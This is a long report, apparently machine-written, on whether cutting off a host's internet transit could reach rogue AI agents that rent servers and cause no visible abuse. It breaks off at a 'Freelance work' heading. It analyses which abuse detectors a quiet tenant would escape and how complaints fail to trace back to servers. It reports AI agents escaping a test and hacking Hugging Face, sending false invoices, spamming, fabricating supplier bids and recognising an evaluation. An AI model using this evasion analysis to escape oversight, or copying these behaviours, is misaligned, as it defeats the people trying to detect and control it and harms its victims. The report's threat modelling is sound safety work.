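# Whether cutting off internet transit can reach hosts whose AI tenants cause no visible abuse

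## How a network is cut off from the internet, and why past cutoffs followed abuse

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks whose operators carry traffic for one another. Each network is an autonomous system (AS), which has a single operator and an identifying number and announces its own addresses to the other networks. An AS can belong to a university, a phone company, or a hosting company that rents out servers from one floor of an office building. A hosting company's customers want servers that anyone in the world can reach, which the company can offer only while other networks carry its traffic. Several times since 2008, the operators of other networks have stopped carrying a hosting company's traffic, which disconnected the company and all its customers from the internet.

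In the early cases, the host was sheltering criminals whose activity outsiders could observe. It is much less clear whether a host could be cut off over an AI program that pays its bills and causes no visible abuse.

### Routes, transit and withdrawal

Suppose a small host controls a block of 256 addresses. Routers elsewhere have no entry for that block until the host announces it. To do so, the host sends neighbouring networks a short message telling them that it can receive traffic for those addresses. The message uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), the standard by which networks exchange routes. A neighbouring network that accepts the message adds its own AS number and passes it on to its neighbours, which do the same. After a few minutes, most routers on the internet hold a path of AS numbers that ends at the host.

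Whether a neighbour passes the announcement on is mostly a matter of money. A transit provider, or upstream, sells exactly this service: it repeats the customer's routes to every network it connects to, and carries the traffic that results in both directions. Two networks may instead peer, which means that they exchange traffic between their own customers, usually without payment, and neither repeats the other's routes to the wider world. So a host with a hundred peers and no transit provider can reach those hundred networks, plus their customers, and nobody else. ("Depeering", the usual loose word for these disconnections, is therefore a poor one. The hosts lost transit that they were paying for.)

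To cut off a host, a transit provider's engineers shut down the BGP session with it or filter out its routes, and the provider's routers send withdrawals to their neighbours. If the host has a second upstream provider, routers elsewhere fall back on the path through that one, and the host's customers may notice only a few minutes of disruption and perhaps some congestion. If the host loses its last upstream provider, no path remains. A packet addressed to the host travels until it reaches a router with no entry for that address, and the router discards it.

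After a cutoff, the host's servers still have power and intact disks, and they can exchange data with each other inside the building, but not with anything outside it. The cutoff removes the host's whole address space, so a bakery's website goes offline along with the criminals' machines. A provider can instead drop traffic for a single address, but the host can then give the tenant another.

### What happened to McColo

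An abuse-tolerant host is a hosting company that knowingly keeps customers despite complaints about them. When it sells this as a service, people in the industry call it a bulletproof host. Ordinary hosts get complaints too, and usually respond by removing the customer. If a host won't, the complainant next turns to the host's upstream providers.

McColo, a small company with servers in an office tower in San Jose, California, is an example. Its customers hosted child sexual abuse images, fake pharmacies and the controllers of botnets (large sets of infected computers that take instructions from a remote operator), and complaints had no effect, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009). *Another one bytes the dust*, by Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of abusive addresses, says the organisation had been raising the alarm for several years. The police had not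 helped either. A federal official told Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, that investigators had looked at the company but found it hard to build a case that would persuade a jury of its complicity (*How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?*, 2008).

Years of complaints about McColo had achieved nothing. Then the Post compiled the findings of several groups of security researchers and took them to McColo's two upstreams, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing. Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now* (2008) dates that contact to Monday, 10 November 2008. The email security company IronPort saw McColo's connection go down at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time the next day, one of its managers said in Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008).

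Spam fell as soon as McColo was cut off, but reports vary on how much. Krebs's *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (2008) gives IronPort's figure as roughly 66 percent, while Computerworld gives it as more than 40 percent. CRN's *ISP McColo Shut Down After Connection Found To Spammers* gives "at least 60 percent", but its daily totals of 190 billion and 112 billion messages work out to a 41 percent fall. Spamhaus measured a fall of about 60 percent in attempted deliveries and noted reports elsewhere of 5 to 90 percent. It sensibly attributes most of that spread to differences in filtering. Mail providers that already refused connections from known bad addresses had never counted most of the botnet spam, so they saw little change.

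Clayton's data avoid some of this because they come from several stages of filtering at one British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, over seven weeks. They confirm the drop. For customers whose mail the provider checked for non-existent recipients, it rejected as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the cutoff and around 50,000 a day afterward. The drop was temporary because the botnets' operators found other hosts, some of them in Russia.

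### The spam came from somewhere else

Most of the spam came from hundreds of thousands of infected home and office computers around the world, which received their instructions from McColo's servers in San Jose. When the routes to those servers disappeared, the controllers of six major botnets lost contact with their bots, which then sat idle.

A botnet controller is already a fairly quiet customer, which is important for the comparison with an AI tenant. Its upstream provider sees a server exchanging data with many computers, as most servers do. Benny Ng, Hurricane Electric's director of infrastructure, called the abuse "nearly imperceptible". He told Krebs that the company monitored blocklists of spam-sending addresses, but that even those lists would not have flagged McColo's controllers.

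The control servers caused little visible abuse themselves, but researchers found them through the infected computers they controlled, which sent large amounts of spam. An infected computer can only receive commands if its malware contains some way to find the control server, and an analyst who gets hold of the malware can use it to find the server too. An investigation could therefore start with spam, trace it to an infected computer, and use that computer's malware to find a server in San Jose. Spamhaus remarked after the cutoff that the gangs would now have to infect new computers with malware that did not try to connect to McColo's addresses, which suggests how much the old malware relied on those addresses.

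Some programs housed at McColo did contact their victims directly, by crawling websites to collect email addresses. Project Honey Pot, a volunteer effort running on more than 20,000 websites, gave crawlers a unique dummy address at each site and recorded the internet address of every visitor. Any mail that later arrived at a dummy address could be traced to the crawler that had collected it. Matthew Prince, the project's founder, had tracked McColo's crawlers this way for over two years and attributed more than 30 million spam messages to them.

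The best evidence that the cutoff itself caused the drop in spam came the following Saturday, when McColo bought a connection to the European network Telia through a bandwidth reseller. The servers were in the same place with the same addresses, and the bots began sending again once the servers could be reached. Telia cancelled the route within hours under pressure from security researchers, but by then the operators of the Rustock botnet may have recovered between 10,000 and 15,000 of an estimated 100,000 infected computers.

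Other networks were disconnected in those years. Atrivo, also known as Intercage, had earlier housed many of the same controllers as McColo, and it lost its providers a couple of months before McColo did. In 2009, 3FN was disconnected after the US Federal Trade Commission went to court. Troyak, which served controllers of the Zeus banking malware, was disconnected in 2010.

### Why the evidence had to come from outside

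An upstream provider can disconnect a customer at any time and, in most cases, has the right to do so. The day after McColo was cut off, the engineer Paul Ferguson pointed out in the network operators' discussion that its providers could terminate service if they thought the company had broken its contract. But the providers did not see what the customer was doing. Ng said that Hurricane Electric did not inspect its customers' traffic and considered this illegal under privacy law, and that before the Post's file "there was no compelling overall picture".

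John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, didn't believe this. He compared the upstreams to a motel owner who rents rooms by the hour and claims to be shocked when the police arrive. If Bambenek was right, the upstreams already had the information and acted because the Post embarrassed them. The two accounts suggest different ways to get a provider to act, but in both, someone outside had to have evidence of harm and be willing to show it.

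The same goes for the police. Newman (2008), a computer crimes specialist at the National White Collar Crime Center, wrote in that discussion that American law enforcement is 99 percent reactive and that nobody responds when nobody complains. People complain about spam because it reaches their inboxes, and researchers study botnets because they carry out attacks. Past cutoffs followed abuse because the abuse prompted the complaints and research that documented the case against a network.

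### Rogue AI agents, and whether there are any

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over time without the permission of its developer or of any lawful operator. A quiet AI tenant is a rogue agent that rents and pays for servers but produces no visible abuse, which is harmful activity that a third party could collect evidence of and trace to a network. Such a tenant would test whether cutting off internet transit can reach its host.

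Several works from 2026 describe parts of how such a tenant would operate. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes, as a future possibility, systems that acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware.) These abilities are usually called autonomous replication and adaptation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) outlines how the agent would fund itself. Customers pay into a cryptocurrency wallet that the agent controls, and the agent spends from it on inference (running the model), servers and transaction fees, keeping a reserve for months when income falls short. The agent uses cryptocurrency because it has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account.

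As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed an agent operating like this. In the most serious incident behind the year's many headlines about escaped AI, agents that OpenAI was testing in July got out of their isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. But these agents were part of an OpenAI test, and none of them had to pay for a server.

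Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines into a breakout, a misconfigured evaluation, a handoff of trust to the host machine involving the coding tool Cursor, and a controlled study with a decoy system. None involves an AI acting as an independent tenant. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly writes that AI systems have broken into and out of things, while full escape remains hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

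Sources disagree about how close AI systems are to escaping and acquiring resources. Ortutay (2026) interviewed sceptics for the Associated Press article *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. They point out that the agents in these incidents were working towards goals that people had set. A few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) judged in *Signals in the Noise* that doing so needs capabilities that current systems had not fully demonstrated, though the gap was "narrowing rapidly". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) identifies the more stubborn obstacle, which is that a rogue frontier system would have to steal or recreate its own weights and then find a lot of specialised hardware to run them on.

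The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that quiet tenants do not exist. Outsiders by definition do not notice a quiet tenant, so the news would be similar whether there were a few or none. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The weights and hardware problem is probably better evidence that there are few or none.

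### The chain from tenant to cutoff

The McColo story breaks into five steps, each of which needed the one before it:

1. The tenant does something that leaves evidence outside the host's network (O).
2. Somebody detects it (D).
3. Somebody traces it to the host's network (T).
4. Somebody exposes it, by publishing the evidence or delivering it privately (E).
5. The upstreams act, and enough of them withdraw that no path remains (C).

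If every cutoff has to pass through all five, the chance of one over some period, say a year, is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(C) = P(O)\,P(D \mid O)\,P(T \mid O,D)\,P(E \mid O,D,T)\,P(C \mid O,D,T,E)$$

For McColo, the first three terms were close to 1 for years. The fourth was missing, at least in a form that upstream providers would take seriously, until the Post supplied it. The fifth followed within a day.

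In an invented example, a spam gang's five terms are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, which makes its chance of a cutoff in the year about 10 percent. For a quiet tenant with a first term of 0.02 and the same other terms, the chance is about 0.2 percent. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest term, so this tenant's risk would be at most 2 percent even if detection, tracing and exposure became certain and every upstream acted on every report. Campaigning for stricter transit providers affects only the last term, so it would do little to raise the risk for a quiet tenant, whose low first term is the main limit.

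The way around this is for evidence to enter at a later step. A developer might discover that someone has copied its model and learn where the copy went. An employee of the host might look at what a machine is running, or a court might order a payment firm to open its books. Call any such event X. When P(O) is close to zero, nearly all the remaining risk comes from this side door:

$$P(C) \approx P(X)\,P(C \mid X)$$

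The McColo case doesn't show how large either of these is. McColo's upstream providers acted on evidence of harm to third parties, and a report that a paying customer is running a model it shouldn't have doesn't by itself show such harm.

Cutting off a network disconnects all its tenants, including those that caused no abuse. An AI agent hosted at McColo would have lost its connection when the network was cut off in 2008, however well it behaved. A quiet tenant therefore has a reason to avoid hosts that tolerate abuse. It also has little need for a host that ignores complaints, because nobody is complaining about it. Identity checks and payment are more likely to be obstacles, so it will probably use a host that accepts cryptocurrency and asks few questions, and that host's other customers may be respectable.

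## How outsiders measure abuse on a network, and what they miss

Before anyone can trace or expose a tenant, someone outside the host has to notice it, usually a security company, researcher or volunteer. These groups run sensors, collect complaints and publish lists, and nearly all of their methods work only if the tenant does something to a stranger.

### What each instrument needs the tenant to do

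A spam trap is an email address that no real person uses. Nobody has signed it up for anything, so its owner can treat whatever arrives as unsolicited. The dummy addresses that Project Honey Pot fed to McColo's crawlers worked this way. A tenant can hit a trap only by sending unsolicited mail or harvesting addresses for someone who sends it.

Outsiders partly have to guess how much blocklists rely on traps. In *Fifty questions for Spamhaus with our answers*, MailChannels infers that traps supply much of the detection behind one of Spamhaus's lists of spam sources. In *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers*, Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) used eight feeds of abuse data to help the Dutch police identify the worst hosts in the country. They found that most of the feeds' operators disclosed little about how they collected the data.

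A honeypot is a decoy machine with no legitimate users, so any connection to it is suspicious. It records password guessing, port scans and attempts to exploit old software. A tenant reaches a honeypot by contacting addresses in bulk without knowing what machines use them. An AI agent that connects only to its customers, its suppliers and a payment service has no reason to contact one.

Internet-wide scans instead contact every address and store the replies, which researchers compare with those of known malware control servers. This works only if the tenant runs a service that answers strangers in a recognisable way. A scan will also find an agent's web server if it has one, but a normal reply from that server is not evidence of abuse. Control servers also make up a small part of the abuse data. In the Dutch figures for 2014, a feed for the Zeus banking malware held 72 addresses, and a general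 malware feed held 7,702.

Complaints are another source of data on abuse. Noroozian and colleagues point out that hosts typically learn of abuse only when somebody notifies them, and their eight feeds included takedown requests from the Dutch police and reports to a child abuse hotline. But a victim or witness can complain only if they know that something is wrong and can connect it to an address.

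A tenant can also become visible because someone else hacks its server. The European Commission's *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022) estimated that about 25 percent of phishing domains and 41 percent of domains distributing malware belonged to legitimate owners whose sites had been hacked. The same could happen to an AI agent that ran insecure server software. But the complaint would be about a hacked web server, and the agent could satisfy the host by cleaning it up.

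### Blocklists of whole networks

Spamhaus publishes lists at several levels. The Spamhaus Blocklist covers individual addresses and ranges, including those of services that support spam or malware operations. Spamhaus counts bulletproof hosting among these services. DROP ("Don't Route Or Peer") covers blocks of addresses from which Spamhaus advises networks to refuse all traffic. ASN-DROP does the same for entire autonomous systems, so it is the closest of these lists to a transit cutoff.

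According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, ASN-DROP contains networks that professional spam or cybercrime operations have hijacked or leased for purposes such as spreading malware and running botnet controllers, and that "send no legitimate traffic". A shorter statement of the criteria on the same page omits the condition about legitimate traffic and requires only that Spamhaus has observed such an operation hijacking or leasing the network. *The return of the ASN-DROP* (Arnold, 2023) described the relaunched list a little more broadly, as covering networks highly likely to announce malicious address ranges or to supply transit to them.

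A host with one quiet AI tenant and a few hundred ordinary customers meets none of these descriptions. It sends legitimate traffic, and no spam or cybercrime operation has leased it. An agent that had stolen its own weights might count as a cybercrime operation on a broad reading, but it would occupy one server, and the criteria concern control of the whole network. Spamhaus excludes any space under a legitimate network's control from its DROP list of address blocks, even when persistent and well-known spammers are using it.

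Spamhaus can extend a listing from one address to a whole network. According to Egressif, a vendor that quotes Spamhaus's policy, this can happen when the network ignores notices for a significant period, lets removed spammers return, or behaves like a bulletproof host. All of these triggers begin with abuse that Spamhaus has already found, but once a network's record is bad enough, a listing can also cover addresses that have done nothing. In *Spamhaus flags any IP announced by our ASN as a criminal network*, Zhi (2023) complained to other network operators that Spamhaus had listed blocks the company had announced but not started to use. Another operator looked up two of the company's blocks and, based on the records there, doubted that Spamhaus had misjudged it. A quiet tenant on such a network would share the listing because of its neighbours.

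### Abuse density

A raw count of listed addresses makes every large host look bad, so analysts usually divide by some measure of size. The simplest version is abuse density:

$$\text{abuse density} = \frac{\text{listed addresses}}{\text{announced addresses}}$$

Suppose a host announces 512 addresses, and 80 of them appear on blocklists. Its density is 80/512, or 15.6 percent, which is very high. If 80 quiet AI tenants replaced the tenants at those addresses, renting the same servers and paying the same bills, the density would fall to zero. A small, well-run university network would get the same score, and so would a network with no tenants.

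Versions of this calculation are widely used. Shue, Kalafut and Gupta, in *Abnormally Malicious Autonomous Systems and their Internet Connectivity*, combined ten blocklists with their own spam data to look for networks with a disproportionate share of abuse. Interisle's *DROP These Hosting Networks Before They Get the Drop on You* examines 42 networks on ASN-DROP and treats a small address block with a lot of spam, phishing or malware as a sign of bulletproof hosting. Bayer and colleagues divided by domains instead of addresses, and found hosts where up to 3,000 of every 10,000 domains were involved in spam.

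The method has biases that its users know well. The blocklists barely overlap. When Noroozian and colleagues counted domain-address pairs across their eight feeds, 93 percent appeared in only one feed, so a host's score depends a good deal on which feeds the analyst has. The denominator includes many announced addresses that host nothing, which makes large networks look cleaner. The 80 bad tenants in the example would give a density of 0.12 percent on a network of 65,536 addresses. In the numerator, an address with one phishing page counts the same as an address with hundreds.

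Abuse is also hard to attribute to a single hosting company. A hosting company shares its AS with seven others on average, according to earlier work that Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017) cite in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* To find out how much a host's abuse count reflects its conduct, they modelled the number of phishing sites at 45,358 hosting providers. Structural factors alone, mainly size and type of business, explained 84 percent of the variation. This supports the complaint Dutch hosting companies made in 2013 that their country simply had a lot of servers, after the security firm McAfee ranked it third in the world for botnet control servers.

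An analyst could reduce most of these errors by adding feeds, counting only the addresses in use and separating the companies that share a network. None of these corrections would raise the score of a host with quiet AI tenants, because those tenants add nothing to the abuse count.

### Watching routes instead of traffic

A detector that did not need to observe abuse would avoid the problem, and *ASwatch* (Konte, Perdisci and Feamster, 2015) seems at first to be one. It aims to identify malicious networks purely from their routing behaviour. It looks for instability in public BGP announcements, such as short-lived routes and "aggressive re-wiring", where a network keeps changing the other networks it connects through.

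ASwatch detected up to 93 percent of known malicious networks, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Over nearly three years, it caught about 72 percent of the malicious networks that were observable in that time. BGP Ranking, CIRCL's system for scoring networks by the malicious activity at their addresses, caught about 34 percent. CIRCL's *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper* (2015) reports that comparison without disputing it.

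Because malicious networks are rare, even a 5 percent false-positive rate can mean that most flagged networks are not malicious. Suppose that 100 of 50,000 networks are malicious. At its best detection rate, ASwatch would flag 93 of the 100, but it would also flag 2,495 of the other 49,900, so fewer than 4 percent of the flagged networks would be malicious. An investigator could use such a list to decide where to look first, but a transit provider could not reasonably use it as grounds for disconnecting customers.

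For quiet tenants, the bigger difficulty is that malicious networks have unstable routes because other people notice the abuse. After complaints, an upstream ends the contract and the host finds another, or a block of addresses gets onto blocklists and the host stops announcing it. ASwatch does not measure abuse, but much of what it measures is how the host reacts when others notice it. If nobody complains about the tenants, the host can keep the same upstreams for years, and its routes will look like those of any other small company.

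Even a host with very bad tenants can have stable routes. From 2013 a company in a decommissioned NATO bunker in Germany offered to host everything except child pornography and anything related to terrorism. Some 600 police officers seized the premises in September 2019. In *CyberBunker 2.0*, Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021) traced the host's three address blocks through routing tables that five public collectors had archived every eight hours, from June 2013 until the raid. Each block had the same upstreams throughout. The researchers looked only for changes of upstream and did not run ASwatch itself, so some other routing feature might have given the host away. But ASwatch would have lacked one of its main signals, and a host whose tenants caused less visible abuse would presumably be even harder to detect.

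The CyberBunker kept its transit for six years even though it appeared in abuse records. The researchers learned of two of its three address blocks through old Spamhaus listings, which described the operator as a known host of professional spammers and cybercriminals.

Kopp and colleagues also had samples of the traffic itself, which few outsiders get. A very large internet provider and a large exchange point, where many networks interconnect, supplied six weeks of records from the summer of 2019. The records included details such as the networks involved, the ports and the packet sizes, but no message contents. Connections on the port for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, were more frequent than connections to encrypted websites because of a scan for vulnerable customer routers that covered the equivalent of more than 88,000 blocks of 256 addresses. The host's web traffic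 also contained an unusual number of packets between 200 and 300 bytes long, which the researchers did not see in traffic from two other large hosts. They think these packets probably carried commands to infected machines.

So a carrier can learn something about tenants without reading their messages. But the researchers already knew which addresses to examine, and they again found the tenants' dealings with strangers. This doesn't show whether a running model leaves a comparable pattern. The websites were less informative than the traffic. The researchers recovered old copies of 468 of them, and nearly three quarters were blogs, parked domains or pages that fitted no category. Only 33 were classified as drug sites, although prosecutors accused the host of housing a marketplace with most of Sweden's online drug trade.

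### What MaxiDed's own records showed

Researchers can rarely compare what outsiders see of a host with the host's own records. Dutch and Thai police made this possible in May 2018, when they seized the servers of MaxiDed, a company registered in the Caribbean state of Dominica that openly sold hosting for abusive purposes. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyses more than seven years of MaxiDed's orders, payments and server records.

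MaxiDed had no AS or addresses of its own. It ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers that they would rent from legitimate hosting companies, and it kept 20 percent of each sale. Each offer stated which kinds of abuse were allowed. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, which the study calls "upstream providers" although they supplied servers, not transit. MaxiDed therefore had no network to disconnect, and its customers' abuse was counted against the companies whose addresses they used, where it was mixed with everyone else's traffic.

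Public registration records were little help in tracing MaxiDed. The researchers picked 22 reputable suppliers, drew ten MaxiDed servers at random from each, and looked up who held the addresses. The records showed that the supplier had passed the address on to someone else in only 24 percent of cases, and none pointed to MaxiDed.

The researchers also checked MaxiDed's addresses against leading abuse feeds covering spam, phishing, malware and botnet controllers. Not every feed had data for every year. The last column below adds the feeds' figures together as if no address appeared on more than one feed, so it is an upper bound on their combined coverage.

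| Year | MaxiDed addresses | Flagged by the feed that caught most | Most that all feeds could have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 985 | 85 (9%) | 128 (13%) |
| 2017 | 906 | 40 (4%) | 72 (8%) |
| 2018 | 145 | 20 (14%) | 20 (14%) |

Coverage is somewhat better for one feed when measured by domains. Spamhaus's domain list flagged 696 of the 3,573 domains that MaxiDed's customers had in 2017, or 19 percent.

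Not all of the rest was abuse that the feeds had missed. Many customers wanted servers for file sharing or video streaming, which feeds of phishing and malware do not cover. About a third of paying customers never bought a package that allowed abuse. Still, this was one of the largest abuse-tolerant hosts then known, and Noroozian and colleagues, who could compare the feeds with data from inside the host, called the feeds' coverage "quite disappointing".

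Complaints did not do much better. A supplier that received enough of them could shut a server down before the customer's lease ended, but this happened to at most 23 percent of the servers in any of the study's risk categories. Suppliers shut down about 15 percent of the servers sold for scanning, which is a fairly noisy activity. They also shut down about 16 percent of the servers whose terms allowed no abuse, because some customers had bought the cheaper package and abused it anyway. Another 6,483 servers ran until their leases expired, and a quiet AI tenant's server would look like one of these.

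MaxiDed's median price was 40 to 54 percent higher when it permitted abuse. A tenant that caused no visible abuse could avoid the extra charge by renting the same machine from the original supplier. Nothing in the study suggests that the supplier would have known any more about what the machine was for.

Police took down MaxiDed after an investigation that included more than two years of wiretapping on its customer-management server. Such evidence from inside the business could in principle also reveal a tenant that causes no visible abuse, but the police needed a reason to begin the wiretap.

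Most of the abuse-tolerant hosts that Spamhaus tracks now use this layered arrangement, getting their addresses, premises and connectivity from separate companies, often through shell firms (Arnold 2025, *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting*). Some brokers who lease out addresses keep such poor registration records that outsiders can't tell a broker is involved. So even an investigator who has found a suspicious server may have trouble establishing whose customer is using it. In an exchange that Arnold presents as typical, the server's owner has only an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet for the person renting it.

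### Twenty-five watched networks in 2026

*Bulletproof Hosting Watch* (kevlar-agent, 2026) gives more recent figures. It is a weekly count of what 25 hosting networks reputed to tolerate abuse send to two sets of sensors. A software agent compiles the count, and the sensors vary in what they cover, so it is rougher evidence than the academic studies.

In the edition of 5 October, 15 of the 25 networks produced no events on the HoneyLabs honeypots. But 12 of those 15 appeared on a second set of sensors, called Sponge, so they had not gone quiet. One of them, Kaopu Cloud HK, was the most active network on the list there, with about 1.6 million sessions. According to a later edition by kevlar-agent, HoneyLabs probably missed this activity because much of Kaopu's traffic uses protocols that its sensors do not record.

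That later edition, of 30 November, counted Sponge sessions differently, so its totals can't be compared with October's. Thirteen networks now produced no HoneyLabs events, and seven produced nothing on either set, probably because they had so few active hosts. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, found only 67 across all seven networks, and none on two of them.

Censys found 4,587 hosts on UFO-AS, but in the whole week the network accounted for only two Sponge sessions, both from a single address, and no HoneyLabs events. These counts would be the same whether the other machines belonged to ordinary businesses or to criminals whose work involves no scanning, and even if a few of them were running AI agents that sold translations.

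Scans and honeypots complement each other to some extent. Of ten highly active addresses that the October edition looked up in Censys, five exposed no service, so a scan alone would have missed them even though they were attacking other machines. Both methods would miss an agent that makes only outgoing connections, and only to businesses that expect them.

### The Dutch host that went quiet

According to Spamhaus, one abuse-tolerant host deliberately made itself much less visible. Arnold describes the host, without naming it, as a long-running company in the Netherlands that owns its data centre and servers. After police raided it in 2020, it largely cleared its networks of malware distribution, phishing and botnet controllers. It now appears to limit its customers to pirated content and similar material, which security researchers pay less attention to. Arnold thinks hosts do this to stay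 in business and avoid a full takedown.

If that was the aim, it has worked so far. As of November 2025 the company was still operating, with several of the largest carriers as upstreams, a presence at Dutch internet exchanges through decoy providers, and addresses that hardly ever changed. A system like ASwatch would have little to detect in such steady connections. The company's abuse density has presumably fallen too, although Arnold gives no figures.

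The case is only a partial model for a host with quiet AI tenants. Piracy draws complaints from copyright holders, and the police, not a transit provider, prompted the clean-up. But the case does show that a host can drop the activities security researchers look for, keep customers others would turn away, and stay connected for years. Spamhaus still classes the company as a bulletproof host, but Spamhaus can point to a raid and a long history of abuse. A host whose only unusual tenants had been quiet from the start would have no such history.

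## How an AI agent could earn money, and which methods draw complaints

An AI tenant that avoids visible abuse has to earn its rent every month without giving anyone a reason to complain to its host. Fraud is more likely to draw complaints than work that satisfies customers, because it creates victims. Where those complaints go also matters for a transit cutoff. Someone who finds a strange charge on a card calls the bank, and a disappointed client writes to the freelance platform, but neither is likely to know which server the agent runs on.

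### Who complains, and to whom

The table below sorts six sources of income by how each one works, not by measured complaint rates.

| Source of income | Who might complain | Who hears about it first | Does the complaint lead to a server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud and scams | Victims and their banks | Banks, payment firms, email services, police | Often to the fake website or the sender of the messages |
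| Mining on hijacked machines | Owners of the machines | Their cloud or security company | Often, through the break-in or the control server |
| Freelance work under a false identity | Clients, or the person whose identity it is | The freelance platform | Rarely, as clients see only an account |
| Trading | Almost nobody, unless the agent manipulates prices | The exchange or a regulator | Rarely |
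| Selling content or software | Buyers and copyright holders | Payment firms, app stores, the website's host | To the shop, which may be on a different server |
| Selling access to a model | Buyers, or the developer if the weights are stolen | The seller, then the host | Yes, if buyers connect to the model's server directly |

The number of complaints that reach the host in a month is roughly

$$\text{complaints reaching the host} = N \times c \times t$$

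where $N$ is the number of people the agent deals with, $c$ is the share who complain, and $t$ is the share of complaints that somebody can trace to the server. In an invented example, an agent sends 10,000 phishing messages, 0.5 percent of the recipients complain, and 40 percent of the complaints lead to the server. The host hears about this tenant 20 times. A freelancing agent with 100 clients might do such poor work that half of them complain, but if only one complaint in a thousand leads to the server, the host can expect to hear about it once in 20 months.

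The value of $t$ depends on how the agent sets up its business. A scammer can use a commercial email service and host the fake shop with a different company from the one hosting the model. The victims' evidence then leads to the email service and the shop. Unlike botnet malware, a fake invoice doesn't have to contain any way of finding the machine behind it, so even an agent that commits fraud may not expose the server running its model.

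Mining cryptocurrency on hijacked machines is harder to hide, because an agent that looks for victims by scanning and guessing passwords will run into honeypots. An agent can also mine on hardware it already has, as an agent called ROME did on its developers' processors during training. If an agent rents a server at the market price, though, the coins it mines are usually worth less than the rent.

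### Businesses that AI agents have run

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, has tested whether leading models can make a profit with real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five businesses. Each business launched on 30 November 2026 with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

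All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Fable made 11 of those sales, for $697.91. Most of that revenue came from same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, and a translation service it set up sold one job. Fable's losses imply that it spent about $1,711, much of it on advertising. About 1.7 percent of clicks on its ads led to a purchase, compared with a typical 4 percent for businesses run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,642, so Fable would still have lost a little money. Astra ranked first despite selling nothing, because it spent so little that it lost only $89 per business.

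Andon Labs had banned cold outreach (unsolicited messages to strangers) and required easy refunds, which removed two common reasons for complaint. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) had fewer restrictions. Seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours, but none earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, then sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one user complained in a public thread.

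Behaviour like this could draw attention to a quiet tenant, but the reactions came from email services and from a person on the internet. Someone who received one of Qwen's invoices could have complained to a payment company, and would have had no particular reason to ask which machine the model was running on.

Bottleneck Labs also ran a shorter trial, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, with a similar outcome. The agent had 24 hours to grow a working iPhone app with 61 users. It made some legitimate improvements to the code, but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It ended with 66 users and no new revenue. The company puts the loss at $447, but only $99.50 left the agent's account, so most of the rest presumably went on inference.

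Agents have done better with a captive market. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office, with several odd failures. The project's second phase added better software and shops in New York and London, and Anthropic found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The customers were employees who already knew about the shop and were curious about it. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) follows the experiment's growth into AI-run stores and cafés open to the public. The public stores are a harder test, and by September a visitor to the one in San Francisco found no customers and heavy losses, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

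The best evidence for longer runs comes from a simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee, while some suppliers try to cheat it and some customers demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with $15,515, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had $8,314. Before inference costs, that is a profit of about $1,250 a month for Astra and $650 for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

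Some of the money in these runs came from conduct that would draw complaints in real life. Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in the summer while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Scores can also understate what a model could do. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled the paper about it. It suspected that its trading partners were fake, placed orders too small for the wholesale price, and finished twelfth. An agent dealing with real suppliers might place larger orders.

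### Freelance work

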